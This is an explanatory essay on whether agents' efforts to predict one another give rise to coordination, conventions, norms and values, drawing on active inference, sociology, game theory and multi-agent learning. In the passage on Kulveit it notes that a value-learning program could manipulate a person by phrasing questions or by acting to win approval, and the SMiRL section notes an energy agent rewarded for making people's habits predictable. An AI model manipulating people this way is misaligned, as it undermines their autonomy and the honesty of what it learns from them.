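# Mutual uncertainty reduction among agents as a source of coordination, norms and values

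## Background: prediction, uncertainty, conventions and norms

When two strangers meet, each has to act without knowing what the other will do, and often the best move for one depends on the other's move. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor can each step left or right, and they collide only if they guess wrongly about each other. Each can reduce their own uncertainty by watching the other, and reduce the other's by moving early and obviously to one side. "Mutual uncertainty reduction" is the process in which agents learn to predict one another and also act in ways that make themselves easier to predict. The question is whether the wish to reduce uncertainty about one another can produce coordination, and then norms and even values.

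Mutual uncertainty reduction is an idea that appears, in different terms, in neuroscience, sociology, game theory and multi-agent learning (the study of programs that learn alongside one another), but there is no single established theory of it. In all of these fields, an "agent" is anything that observes and acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

### Surprisal and entropy

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from information theory and is defined in terms of surprisal. If an agent gives an event probability p, the event's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. Surprisal is zero for an event the agent thought certain, and it rises as the probability falls. Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

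A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because heads and tails each have a surprisal of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The biased coin is easier to predict overall because tails, though more surprising, is rare.

Entropy in this sense is a property of the agent's beliefs, and a confident agent can be wrong. Someone who is 90% sure that the stranger will step left has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a surprisal of 3.32 bits if the stranger steps right. Becoming certain is therefore different from becoming a good predictor, although "reducing uncertainty" can refer to either.

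### Free energy and active inference

Much of the neuroscience in this area uses active inference, the theory that agents perceive, learn and act so as to minimise a quantity called free energy. The theory starts from a generative model, which is an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world cause its observations. In the corridor the hidden state is the stranger's intention and the observation might be a glance to one side. To work out the surprisal of the glance exactly, the agent would have to add up the probability of the glance under every possible hidden state. With two intentions this is easy, but with realistic numbers of causes it is usually out of reach. Free energy is a substitute that the agent can compute. Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, give the standard formula, which, with the terms for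 action left out, reads:

F = D( Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ) − ln P(o)

Here o is the observation, s the hidden state, P the generative model and Q the agent's current belief about the hidden state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and never negative. The first term is thus the distance between what the agent believes and what it ought to believe given the observation, and the last term, −ln P(o), is the surprisal. (With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Since D cannot fall below zero, free energy can never be smaller than surprisal, which is why it serves as an upper bound. The same quantity can take another form:

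F = D( Q(s) ‖ P(s) ) − E( ln P(o | s) )

E is an average over the agent's current beliefs. The divergence in this version is called the complexity and measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its earlier ones. The average, called the accuracy, measures how well its beliefs account for the observation. The agent already has everything in the second form, so it can lower F without computing the surprisal.

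Suppose you meet a stranger in the corridor and think they are equally likely to go left or right. You believe that a person who means to go left glances left with probability 0.8, and that a person who means to go right glances left with probability 0.2. The stranger glances left. You gave that glance an overall probability of 0.5, so its surprisal is 1 bit. If you leave your belief at 50/50, your free energy is 1.32 bits. If you move to the correct belief, 80% for left, your free energy falls to exactly the surprisal, 1 bit, and no other belief would make it lower.

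Besides revising its beliefs, an agent can change what it observes. In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith (2015) describe bodily movement as a case of this, in which the brain predicts where the limbs will be and reflexes then move them until the prediction comes true. An agent that can change either its beliefs or the world needs a way to decide which to change, and this is one use of precision. Precision is the agent's confidence in a signal or belief, formally the inverse of its variance. It determines how much weight a prediction error (the difference between what the agent predicted and what it observes) receives. For example, clearly seeing someone step to the left should change your beliefs more than half-seeing them glance that way in bad light.

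To choose between plans an agent has to look ahead, to observations it has not yet made. In active inference it scores each plan u by its expected free energy, where lower is better:

G(u) = − E( ln Q(s | o, u) − ln Q(s | u) ) − E( ln P(o | c) )

The first average is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state by following the plan. The second is the expected value of the plan, or how closely its likely outcomes fit the agent's prior preferences, written as c in the formula. A prior preference is a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as a goal. An agent that "wants" to get past the stranger gives a high probability to a smooth passage and a low one to a collision. Collisions therefore count as surprising, and the agent acts to avoid them. Albarracin and colleagues also split the same score into risk, the gap between the outcomes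 the agent anticipates and those it prefers, and ambiguity, the vagueness of the observations the plan would produce.

The agent then picks plan u with probability proportional to exp(−γG(u)). Here γ is another precision, the agent's confidence in its own scoring. If two plans differ by one unit of expected free energy, an agent with γ = 1 takes the better plan about 73% of the time and an agent with γ = 4 about 98% of the time. At γ = 0 it chooses at random. A high γ therefore makes an agent easier to predict for anyone who knows its scores.

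The formula does not determine what c contains. An agent with a prior preference for collisions would minimise its expected free energy by walking into people. Anyone who claims that values arise from minimising free energy therefore has to explain where the preferences come from.

### Double contingency

Predicting another agent poses a particular difficulty because the other agent, unlike a coin, is also trying to predict its predictor. Friston and Frith describe this using two brains, each of which must model whatever causes its sensations. If the only cause is the other brain, the first must model the second. But the second is also modelling the first, so the first needs a model of the second's model of the first, and so on without end.

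Sociologists had met the same difficulty decades earlier. Talcott Parsons named it "double contingency" in 1951, and Niklas Luhmann took it up in 1984. *Parsons, Luhmann and the Theorem of Double Contingency* (Vanderstraeten, 2002) traces the argument between them. Parsons compared a hungry child's relation to food with its relation to its mother. The child has expectations about both, but only the mother has expectations about the child. What the child gets from her depends on how she reacts to what it does, so the child has to form expectations about her expectations, and she has to form expectations about the child's. If each waits to see what the other will do before deciding, neither can act, even when their interests agree perfectly.

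Parsons's answer was that a shared culture lets people anticipate one another, because they have grown up with the same symbols and norms and have internalised the same values. The obvious objection is that this doesn't explain where the shared culture came from. Parsons conceded part of the point when he wrote in 1968 that a pair of people "always presupposes a culture shared in a wider system".

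Luhmann's answer was that order develops over time through interaction and requires no prior consensus. He described the two parties as black boxes that cannot see into each other and do not need to. One of them makes a tentative first move, such as a glance or a gesture. Because nothing is settled yet, almost any move carries information, and whatever the other does next is a response to it. After a few exchanges, their shared history narrows what each can expect. Luhmann admitted that the pure case is a fiction, since real people always meet with some assumptions about each other. His account also has no formal model, and it does not explain which first moves will become established or why.

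*On the Scalability of Social Order* (Dittrich, Kron and Banzhaf, 2003) simulates this situation on a computer, with no norms or values built in. Two agents take turns showing each other numbered signs, and each keeps a record of how the other has replied. The model uses entropy to measure an agent's certainty. In the paper's worked example, there are two signs, and each agent starts with no idea which reply to expect, which is an entropy of 1 bit. After an agent has seen one reply, its estimate for that situation moves to 54.5% against 45.5%, an entropy of 0.994 bits. One gesture therefore resolves very little uncertainty, and Luhmann's account depends on later gestures building on the first.

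### Coordination games and conventions

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, simplifies the problem further. In a coordination game, agents gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people, A and B, who want to have dinner together and have no preference between two restaurants. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

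| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B is equally likely to go to either restaurant, A's uncertainty is 1 bit and either choice has an average payoff of 0.5. If A is 90% sure that B will go to Luigi's, and that confidence is accurate, A's uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the average payoff from going there rises to 0.9. Because better prediction and higher payoffs go together in this game, it is a poor test of which one motivates people. The same is true of many everyday examples of coordination.

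The philosopher David Lewis built his theory of convention on such games in 1969. He defined a convention as a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects the others to conform, and each prefers general conformity provided that nearly everyone else conforms. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would have preferred to follow had nearly everyone else been following it. Driving on the right is the standard example. Lewis required all of this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is the same infinite regress as in double contingency, but Lewis used it to describe a settled convention, not an obstacle to reaching one. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore, among others, have criticized the common knowledge requirement.

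### Norms and the two kinds of expectation

Not every social situation is a coordination game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Bicchieri (2006) uses in *The Rules We Live By*, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about these payoffs does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two such players would get 1 each instead of 3 even if they could predict each other perfectly, so removing their uncertainty would not help them.

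According to Bicchieri, social norms deal with situations where interests conflict but people can gain jointly. Her definition uses two kinds of expectation: empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it on condition that they believe enough others follow it and enough others think they should follow it too. The normative expectation is enough for some people, but others also need the prospect of sanctions.

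Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma differently. They put mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third, and cooperating with a defector last. They want to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so what the other player will do matters a great deal. Bicchieri says the norm has transformed the dilemma into a coordination game. Prediction becomes useful again, but only because people's preferences now depend on their expectations, and a theory of norms has to explain how that dependence arose.

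Observed behaviour alone will not reveal whether a norm exists. Most people brush their teeth in the morning and would continue whatever they thought others did or expected, so tooth-brushing is a habit. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt. Their norm of reciprocity shaped their behaviour even though they arranged never to have to follow it. An observer who recorded only how predictable people's actions were would probably not be able to tell the habit from the norm.

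Lewis believed that conventions tend to turn into norms. Once a convention holds, each person can see that others expect and prefer him to conform, and that conforming suits him too. He therefore has reason to think he ought to conform, and others have reason to reproach him if he does not. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could keep up a convention indefinitely without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. Her reply seems right as far as it goes, and it means that evidence of a stable convention is not by itself evidence of a norm.

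### What it means for values to emerge

The claim that values emerge from interaction can mean three things. In the weakest sense, interaction makes it useful to conform. A newcomer to a town where most people are honest may find that honesty benefits him, because people there deal only with those whose word they can rely on, but his aims have not changed. In a stronger sense, a shared standard forms when the townspeople come to expect the truth from one another and to think that liars do wrong, though any one of them might comply and privately not care. In the strongest sense, and the only one that involves a value strictly speaking, someone comes to care about honesty for its own sake and tells the truth even where nobody expects it and there is nothing to gain.

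To help distinguish norms from values, Bicchieri asks whether a person who normally tells the truth would continue to do so after learning that people systematically lie. Someone who would stop was following a norm, even if their honesty had become automatic. She allows that norms can become part of people's values and that people may then feel guilt and remorse when they break them, but she holds that these feelings only reinforce conformity to a social norm and never ultimately determine it. Signs of guilt are therefore weak evidence that a standard has become a value.

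The distinction also applies, at least roughly, to active inference. When conforming becomes useful to an agent, its best-scoring plan changes but its prior preferences stay the same. When a shared standard forms, the agents' generative models come to agree about what people do and expect of one another. An agent would come to care about the standard for its own sake only if its prior preferences changed. Active inference represents preferences as probabilities, so it distinguishes less sharply than ordinary speech between expecting an outcome and wanting it.

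Accounts differ on what moves agents from one of these stages to the next. In the mutual account, agents coordinate and form norms because each gains from predicting the others and from being predictable to them. A simpler view is that a single agent minimising its own prediction error is enough to explain everything, since other agents are part of the world it has to predict. An older account, from economics and game theory, explains these changes by payoffs and sanctions, and treats expectations as mattering only for what people stand to gain or lose by them.

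## The single-agent view: other agents are part of what one predicts

According to the single-agent view, predicting other people is only a matter of inferring hidden states. The intention of a stranger in a corridor is a hidden state in the same sense as a patch of ice under snow. Other agents cause many of an agent's observations, so an agent that learns what causes its observations will also learn about other agents. It needs no separate motive to understand them or to make itself understood.

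The view can also account for conventions. Suppose a driver new to a country sees 99 oncoming cars in 100 keep to the right. She has a strong prior preference against collisions. Driving on the left would lead to a crash or a swerve at almost every encounter, and driving on the right at about one in a hundred, so keeping right has much lower expected free energy. Nearly all the other drivers share her preference and are in the same position. Keeping right makes her easy for them to predict, but only as a side effect of avoiding a crash, and the explanation would work equally well if she had no idea that other drivers expected anything. It also avoids the regress of double contingency, because a record of which side cars use is enough for her to choose a side. She doesn't have to work out what the other drivers are thinking, which would require models within models.

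This account uses only a generative model and a set of prior preferences, though much of the explanation depends on the preferences.

### Values as set points

Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have proposed grounding those values in prediction error. They describe the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each predicting its own input. A control system sends a positive signal up the hierarchy when its prediction error is small and a negative one when the error is large. In this account, "good" and "bad" are our names for how these signals feel. Familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict, people who are hard to predict seem creepy, and desire is the feeling of noticing an error that action could remove. The proposal's defenders like its simplicity and hope that measuring error signals in the brain would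 take less guesswork than inferring people's values from their behavior.

An obvious difficulty is that chronic pain feels bad even though it is familiar, and a good joke feels good even though it is surprising. Defenders answer that some predictions change very slowly or never. A body with a fixed prediction of being fed will register hunger as an error however often it goes hungry. They explain curiosity similarly, with a control system that expects a certain rate of surprise and sends a negative signal when there is too little. Critics doubt that this would work, because one system steering towards surprise would have to outweigh all the others steering away from it.

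The more basic objection is that the fixed predictions are better described as goals. A thermostat set to 20 °C acts to bring the room to 20 °C, but it would be odd to say that it predicts 20 °C, since a whole winter of cold rooms doesn't change the setting. Engineers call such a value a set point. A model is a prediction if you adjust it to fit the world, and a goal if you adjust the world to fit it. For example, people got far less sugar than they wanted for most of human history, so a good predictor would have learned to expect scarcity. The craving for sugar persisted because it helped people survive and reproduce, regardless of its accuracy as a forecast. Once the important predictions are fixed in this way, the proposal amounts to the claim that people act to bring things to their set points, which is true of any goal-directed system, whatever its goals. The proposal's main defender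 was content to speak of set points instead, which seems to me a large concession.

Predicting and wanting also lead people to plan differently. Someone who predicts a dry afternoon leaves the umbrella at home, while someone who only wants one takes it along. Active inference can represent this difference because it scores plans by comparing anticipated outcomes with preferred ones, but the preferences are then separate from the predictions again. A life of routine also does not show that people value predictability for its own sake. Any agent that has learned its surroundings well will repeat what works, and a person who eats the same five dishes may just like them.

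In a related dispute about AI systems, Ratoff argues that humans do not keep their goals separate from their intellect, and that future AI systems probably won't either, because the goal of both is to minimise prediction error. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) replies that a system fitted to a record of human actions would act like an average human at best, and that the danger comes from the vast range of other goals a system could have. A system fitted to human actions gets its values from the record of those actions, and minimising error only copies them.

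### A mind made of several predictors

Jan Kulveit's 2018 *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes a brain that constantly predicts its sensory input and contains "subprograms" that each track some variable. A subprogram predicts the desirable value of its variable and signals a prediction error when the actual value differs, which creates a need for action. One subprogram might track hunger and another social status, which takes far more computation. Emotions also involve the body. For example, the sight of a lion triggers the release of certain chemicals, the brain senses their effects, and Kulveit guesses that genes insert a reward signal this way. He calls the model a best guess and notes that he has no formal training in neuroscience.

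Kulveit was mainly interested in what such a mind would mean for programs that are meant to learn human values from what people do or say they approve of. In his model, beliefs and motives are hard to separate. Someone whose generative model strongly predicts failure may act in ways that bring it about, because that too reduces prediction error. A program learning from this person's behavior might infer that they wanted to fail.

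Conflict between the subprograms is a further problem, because a person's decisions come out of their interaction and need not maximise any single utility function (a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes). Kulveit compares this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If the joint outcomes of successive rounds are treated as one player's choices, that player will often seem to have no coherent preferences. A program that asks the person questions can therefore get different answers by phrasing them to suit different subprograms, which gives it considerable power to manipulate the person. If the program relies on approval without asking, a capable one could still act to win approval. Another option is to model the whole person, including how the internal conflicts get settled. But if the program runs this model with more computing power than a brain has, some parts may grow faster than others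 and change how the conflicts get settled.

Kulveit also suggests that many individual preferences mostly reflect a wish to have preferences compatible with other people's, and that a person forms them by simulating those people. In a close group of five, much of what A wants may depend on A's simulations of B, C, D and E. Learning A's values from A alone could then be harder than learning from all five together. This is still a single-agent account because all the predicting happens inside A's head, but it makes A's values depend on what the others are like. Kulveit offers no data for this account. If it is right, an observer would need to study the group to understand the individual.

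One reader of the essay objected that most of these conclusions do not depend on predictive processing, the broader theory of the predicting brain that the model starts from. A mind whose parts have conflicting aims would be hard to learn from no matter what those parts were minimising, and ordinary decision theory already has trouble separating beliefs from values. The objection seems right to me, but the practical problem remains.

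### The dark room

Critics of active inference argue that agents that minimise surprise ought to find a dark, quiet room and stay there, which people and animals do not do. They call this the dark-room problem. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, give the usual reply that a dark room will surprise an organism whose model of the world does not predict one. Each organism minimises surprise relative to its own niche, and for most organisms that niche is not a dark room.

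The reply depends on the organism never getting used to the room. For example, an animal's prior preferences might assign a probability of 0.99 to being fed and 0.01 to being hungry. In the dark room it is certain to go hungry, so the outcome has zero entropy, but its surprisal under those preferences is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits. Outside the room the animal finds food 80% of the time. The entropy there is higher, at 0.72 bits, but the average surprisal is only 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 6.64, or about 1.34 bits, so the animal goes out.

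Now suppose the animal's preferences drift towards whatever it has experienced. After a long spell in the room, it gives hunger a probability of 0.99, so being hungry gives it almost no reason to leave, and it stays and starves. To survive, it needs preferences that don't simply follow its experience.

Kulveit accepts the point. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he told Filan that an active inference system with no built-in preferences would explore a little to find out where its sensory input came from, then make its surroundings more predictable, but would have no drive to do anything that evolution favours. The remedy in the literature is "fixed priors", a term Kulveit thinks is unfortunate. An animal cannot remove the error from a low body temperature by deciding that it is a cold animal, so it has to warm itself up. He guesses that evolution had already built control systems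 for variables like this in simpler animals, and later connected a general-purpose predictor to them.

A few such connections could shape much of an animal's behaviour. Kulveit says DNA has too little room to specify a career, but probably enough to make an animal seek food and a mate, protect its body and, in social species, perhaps pursue status. The animal learns the rest. A person with a fixed expectation of warmth learns that 10 °C calls for a sweater, comes to predict that they will be wearing one outdoors, and picks one up on the way out. An ordinary belief now works as a goal. If a wish for status is among the fixed expectations, a person could similarly come to want whatever their neighbours admire, without any wish to be predictable.

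Filan wasn't satisfied that this unites belief and desire. When a belief disagrees with the world, we're supposed to change the belief, but when a desire does, we're supposed to change the world. He imagined predicting a cup in his field of vision while a picture of a cup sat beside him. Looking at the picture would bring a cup into view, but he was supposed to pick up the real one. Kulveit answered that the mathematics is similar in both cases, since the brain can infer the most likely position of its muscles given that it will soon be holding the cup. This explains how a goal turns into a movement, but not what made holding the cup a goal.

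The single-agent view can therefore avoid the dark-room problem, but only if an agent's basic values come from something other than minimising prediction error, such as evolution or a designer.

### Agents that seek the familiar

Programmers can see what happens without built-in preferences by rewarding an agent for nothing except familiarity. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Normally the designer chooses the reward to suit a task. In surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, or SMiRL, it is

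r = log p(s)

where s is the state the agent has just reached and p is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has met so far in the episode. The reward is thus the state's surprisal with the sign reversed, and familiar states bring the most. The agent also receives the current distribution as an input, so it can plan to change what counts as familiar. The paper's illustration is a robot in changeable weather that builds itself a shelter. A shelter is a strange place at first, but once the robot is inside, the weather no longer surprises it.

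Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in environments that become disordered unless the agent intervenes. In Tetris, falling blocks pile up at random unless the player clears them. In the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. Simulated humanoids had to keep their balance at the edge of a cliff or while objects flew at them. The agents learned to play the games and to stay upright with no reward for the task itself. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static environment such an agent may find a trivial solution.

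*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) showed that minimising surprise can lead an agent to act or to stay still, depending on its environment. Among randomly moving butterflies, a surprise-minimising agent learned to catch them, because each catch left one fewer moving about. In a maze where nothing moved, the same kind of agent stood still. An agent rewarded for surprise explored the maze and reached the goal, but it avoided the butterflies.

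Their remedy was an agent that can switch between the two aims. Before each episode an algorithm chooses whether to reward surprise or penalise it. Afterwards it scores the choice by how far the entropy of the states the agent visited, H, differs from the entropy a randomly acting agent would produce:

score = | (H − H_random) / H_random |

A large difference in either direction means the agent has some control over how uncertain its world is. In the maze, this agent consistently found the goal. Hugessen and colleagues contrast it with two earlier successors to SMiRL, which alternate between seeking and avoiding surprise on a fixed schedule. Fickinger and colleagues (2021) set a surprise-minimising player against a surprise-maximising one, and Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a single agent a set of skills for each aim. The new agent's designers still had to build in a motive, replacing the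 earlier one with a preference for control.

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) also uses SMiRL, in an agent that influences how people use energy. The agent's reward is its usual reward for managing energy plus a weighted SMiRL reward. Its surprise falls when people's energy use changes less from day to day, so it has an incentive to steady their habits. An agent can thus reduce its uncertainty about others by making them more predictable, without becoming more predictable itself.

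### Robot swarms that predict their sensors

Other agents are a source of disturbance that a maze lacks. This might rescue a surprise minimiser from inactivity, and Kaiser and Hamann tested the idea with swarms of simulated and real robots. Each robot has two small neural networks. One, the actor, chooses the robot's next move, and the other, the predictor, forecasts what its sensors will read. An evolutionary algorithm keeps and mutates the pairs of networks that score best, and the score is the accuracy of the forecasts:

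F = (1 / TNR) × the sum of (1 − |p − s|)

Here p is a predicted sensor value and s the actual one, and the sum runs over T time steps, N robots and R sensors per robot. A perfect score is 1. The formula has no term for a task or for the shape of the group.

In the simplest experiments, 100 simulated robots moved on a square grid whose edges wrapped around. Each could sense which of 14 nearby cells were occupied, and could turn or move forward one cell if the way was clear. The researchers ran evolution 50 times for every grid size from 11 × 11 to 30 × 30. The median accuracy of the best controllers ranged from 0.71 to 0.93, and was lowest at medium densities. The robots still formed recognisable patterns, gathering in clusters on crowded grids and forming pairs and lines or spreading out when they had more space.

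All the patterns keep the robots in place. In a line, the robots at the two ends face inwards, so no robot can move forward and each robot's sensor readings stay the same from one step to the next. In other patterns, the robots turn on the spot. By arranging themselves this way, the robots in effect create a dark room, where little changes and prediction is easy. The patterns are fairly resilient. When the researchers removed 12 robots from a swarm that had formed lines, the share of robots in lines fell from 82% to 69% and then recovered to almost 80%. Controllers with random networks produced a different mix of patterns on every grid but the smallest, so selection for accurate prediction was shaping the result. A pattern that makes prediction accurate isn't necessarily useful for anything, though.

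The researchers could also choose the pattern by fixing some of the predictions. On the 20 × 20 grid, 25% of runs ended in lines when no predictions were fixed. This rose to 90% when every robot had to predict that the two cells in front of it and the two behind it were occupied. When all 14 predictions were fixed to match a line, every run produced lines. The fixed predictions became goals because evolution could not revise them, which illustrates the argument about set points.

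More realistic simulations gave similar results. Most of the evolved ten-robot swarms stopped moving or circled on the spot. Four-robot swarms in an arena full of small wooden boxes sometimes pushed the boxes into little clusters, though circling was still the most common behaviour.

These experiments support the single-agent view less strongly than they first appear to. The score is an average over the whole swarm, and every robot runs a copy of the same pair of networks. A controller that makes a robot sit still therefore scores well partly because the robot's neighbours can predict it. Selection favours predictable robots, even though no robot represents being predictable as an aim. A stricter test would give the robots different controllers and score each one only on its own predictions.

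### Flocks and shoals

*Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to that test, because each simulated animal reduces only its own free energy. An animal divides most of its surroundings into four sectors of 60° and tracks its average distance to the neighbours in each. Its generative model contains a fixed assumption that each of these distances always drifts back to a particular value, η.

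Suppose η is 1 and the neighbours are 1.5 units away. The animal expects the gap to close. If the gap stays as it is, there is a prediction error, and the animal reduces it by turning towards its neighbours. If they are too close, the error has the opposite sign and the animal turns away. With a single sector the rule is:

change in heading = π × (y′ − μ′) × d

Here y′ is the rate at which the distance is changing, μ′ is the rate the animal predicted, π is the precision it gives to that observation, and d is the average direction of its neighbours. When the observation matches the prediction, the animal keeps its course. Older models of flocking included separate forces for attraction and repulsion, and often a third that made neighbours line up. In this model, attraction and repulsion both follow from one rule and there is no explicit alignment force, yet groups of 50 still travelled together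 in one direction. With more noise in the animals' observations of movement, and a slight change in how smooth the animals took that noise to be, the group began to mill, rotating around a common centre as some fish do. With a shorter preferred distance and some other changes, it became a disordered swarm.

As precision increases, meaning that the animals place more confidence in their observations, the group shifts from travelling to milling. With still more confidence, it travels again. Groups hold together best when confidence is moderate and are more likely to break up when it is very low or very high.

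The group can also follow leaders who make no effort to lead. In another experiment, some members of a group of 30 also expected their distance to a target to shrink to zero. The rest knew nothing of the target and only kept their distance from their neighbours. The whole group reached the target more often when a larger share of its members were informed, and it did so most often when members assigned intermediate precision to their neighbours' distances. With too much precision, they were insensitive to what the informed members contributed. With too little, the group tended to split and only the informed members reached the target.

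Heins and colleagues say these results emerge without explicit rules or goals in the individual animals. But the preferred distance η is hard to see as anything other than a goal, and they call the animals' expectations biased. The statistics exclude every trial in which the group fragmented, meaning that at least one animal strayed more than 2 units from all the others for 3 of the last 10 seconds. They therefore describe how groups behave when they hold together, and are not evidence that groups usually do. The researchers call the work mainly a proof of concept, and they have not fitted the model to the movements of real animals.

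Within those limits, the simulations show that a group can stay together, move in a common direction and pass on information even though no member tries to be predictable. The shared heading resembles a convention, since each animal follows it because the others do and another heading would have served as well. But the simulated animals represent a neighbour only as a distance, and would position themselves in the same way around a cluster of drifting buoys. They have no beliefs about what their neighbours expect of them, so the shared heading is not a social norm by Bicchieri's definition.

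## Why an agent might make itself predictable to others

Unlike the animals in a simulated flock, people know that others expect things of them, and they often act on those expectations. Someone may hold back a cough in a quiet hallway, or stay in a lecture despite needing the toilet, even though nobody would punish them for doing otherwise. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, propose that people do this partly because it keeps everyone else predictable. This is a direct argument for the mutual account, because their model derives an agent's desire to be predictable from its desire to predict others.

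Theriault and colleagues call this motive a sense of should, a felt obligation to do what others expect without aiming for praise, money or another reward. It differs from copying people because they probably know better, from trying to look good, and from moral obligation, which can require someone to defy expectations. They accept that people conform for several of these reasons at once, but argue that reputation can't be the whole explanation because non-conformists are often popular. That argument is rather weak, since people who conform may still be hoping for approval even if others win it by breaking the rules. The case for the sense of should is based mainly on their model.

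### What a surprise costs

The model assumes that brains predict, that prediction errors use energy, and that animals act in advance to avoid that energy use. A brain has to predict because reacting is often too slow. For example, blood pressure has to adjust before a person stands up, or they may faint. Prediction also saves work. If a light is on and the brain expects it to stay on, neurons need to signal only when it goes off.

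The energy saved by having predictable colleagues could be substantial or very small. An adult's brain uses about 20% of the energy the body consumes at rest, and Theriault and colleagues estimate that signalling between neurons takes about 13% of the body's total. That 13% covers all signalling, including the energy used to keep neurons ready to fire. They give no figure for the part used for prediction errors, let alone errors about other people, and they acknowledge that the exact relation between error and energy is unknown. They also accept that starting a mental task raises the brain's energy use only slightly.

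An experiment on rats, cited in the article, provides better evidence that unpredictability does harm. When a signal warned the rats of each shock, their ulcers were half as numerous and half as large as when the shocks came without warning, even if the rats could not avoid them. Shocks are very different from odd remarks in conversation. But the rest of the argument does not depend on the energy premise, because it requires only an agent that dislikes surprises from other people, for whatever reason.

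### Amelia and Bob

The article's example is a woman called Amelia, who receives prediction errors from her own body, from things like the weather and falling rocks, and from other people. Theriault and colleagues use "reciprocal prediction error" for errors from something that is also predicting her. Unlike the weather, her acquaintance Bob might change his behavior because Amelia did something unexpected.

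Suppose Amelia and Bob have coffee together every Tuesday at ten. Amelia's error about Bob is the gap between what he does, b_B, and what she predicted he would do, p_A. Bob's error about Amelia has the same form:

e_A = | b_B − p_A |

e_B = | b_A − p_B |

One week Amelia arrives at half past ten. Bob predicted ten, so his error is large, and he learns something from it. His internal model, X_B, changes. Because his behaviour depends on his model, that may change too, and next week he might come late himself, bring a friend or stay at home. Writing Δ for a change and ∝ for "is proportional to":

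Δb_B ∝ ΔX_B ∝ | b_A − p_B |

Amelia used to know that Bob would be at the table at ten. If she can't tell how he will react to her lateness, her predictions about him get worse, and her error grows with the change in his behaviour:

e_A ∝ Δb_B

Joining these steps gives the central result of the model:

e_A ∝ | b_A − p_B |

Amelia's error in predicting Bob is proportional to the gap between what she does and what he expected her to do. So she keeps him predictable to her by doing what he expects.

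The model represents more complicated behaviour as a list of features, each either present or absent. Suppose Bob expects Amelia to greet him, to sit at their usual table and not to mention work. If she greets him and doesn't mention work but sits at another table, the gap between his expectation and her behaviour is one feature out of three. When he watches her closely, his list may grow, which gives her more ways to surprise him.

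Nobody in this example punishes anyone; Bob only has to learn from his surprise and act on what he has learned. Amelia's surprise produces bodily arousal, such as a faster heartbeat, which she will often find unpleasant. After enough of these experiences, the thought of violating an expectation makes her uneasy, and this unease is the sense of "should". The content of Bob's expectation doesn't matter, so even a pointless custom can be worth following.

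### Where the chain can break

The proportionality sign hides three conditions. Leaving aside whatever Bob does for reasons of his own, they can appear in the formula as three numbers between 0 and 1:

e_A = L × R × U × | b_A − p_B |

L is the share of Bob's surprise that he learns from, R is the share of what he learns that shows in his behaviour, and U is the share of the change in his behaviour that Amelia fails to foresee. If each is one half, Amelia's resulting surprise is an eighth of Bob's. If any of them is zero, she has no reason of this kind to conform.

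L will be low if Bob is sure that Amelia is punctual and blames traffic for one late arrival. He is also harder to surprise if his prediction is vague. Theriault and colleagues use this point about precision to explain why people enjoy surprise presents. Someone who expects a surprise predicts roughly how excited they will be, but not what is in the box. An absurdly expensive gift can still go wrong because it produces more excitement than they predicted.

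R will be low if Bob learns something about Amelia that doesn't change how he treats her. For example, a clerk may find an applicant very strange and still stamp the form. This is probably common in dealings with officials and shop assistants, whose jobs determine most of what they do.

The article itself raises the problem with U, which is that Amelia may know enough about Bob to foresee how he will react. Theriault and colleagues answer that conforming is usually easier, since she then has to predict only that he will carry on as before. This is plausible for people she knows slightly, but many reactions are very regular. An automatic door in some sense predicts empty space and opens when a person violates that prediction, but people who have used the door expect it to open. A neighbour who complains whenever there is music after eleven is nearly as predictable. Amelia can expect a complaint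 if she plays music at midnight, so if she decides against it, she does so to avoid the complaint rather than uncertainty about how the neighbour will react.

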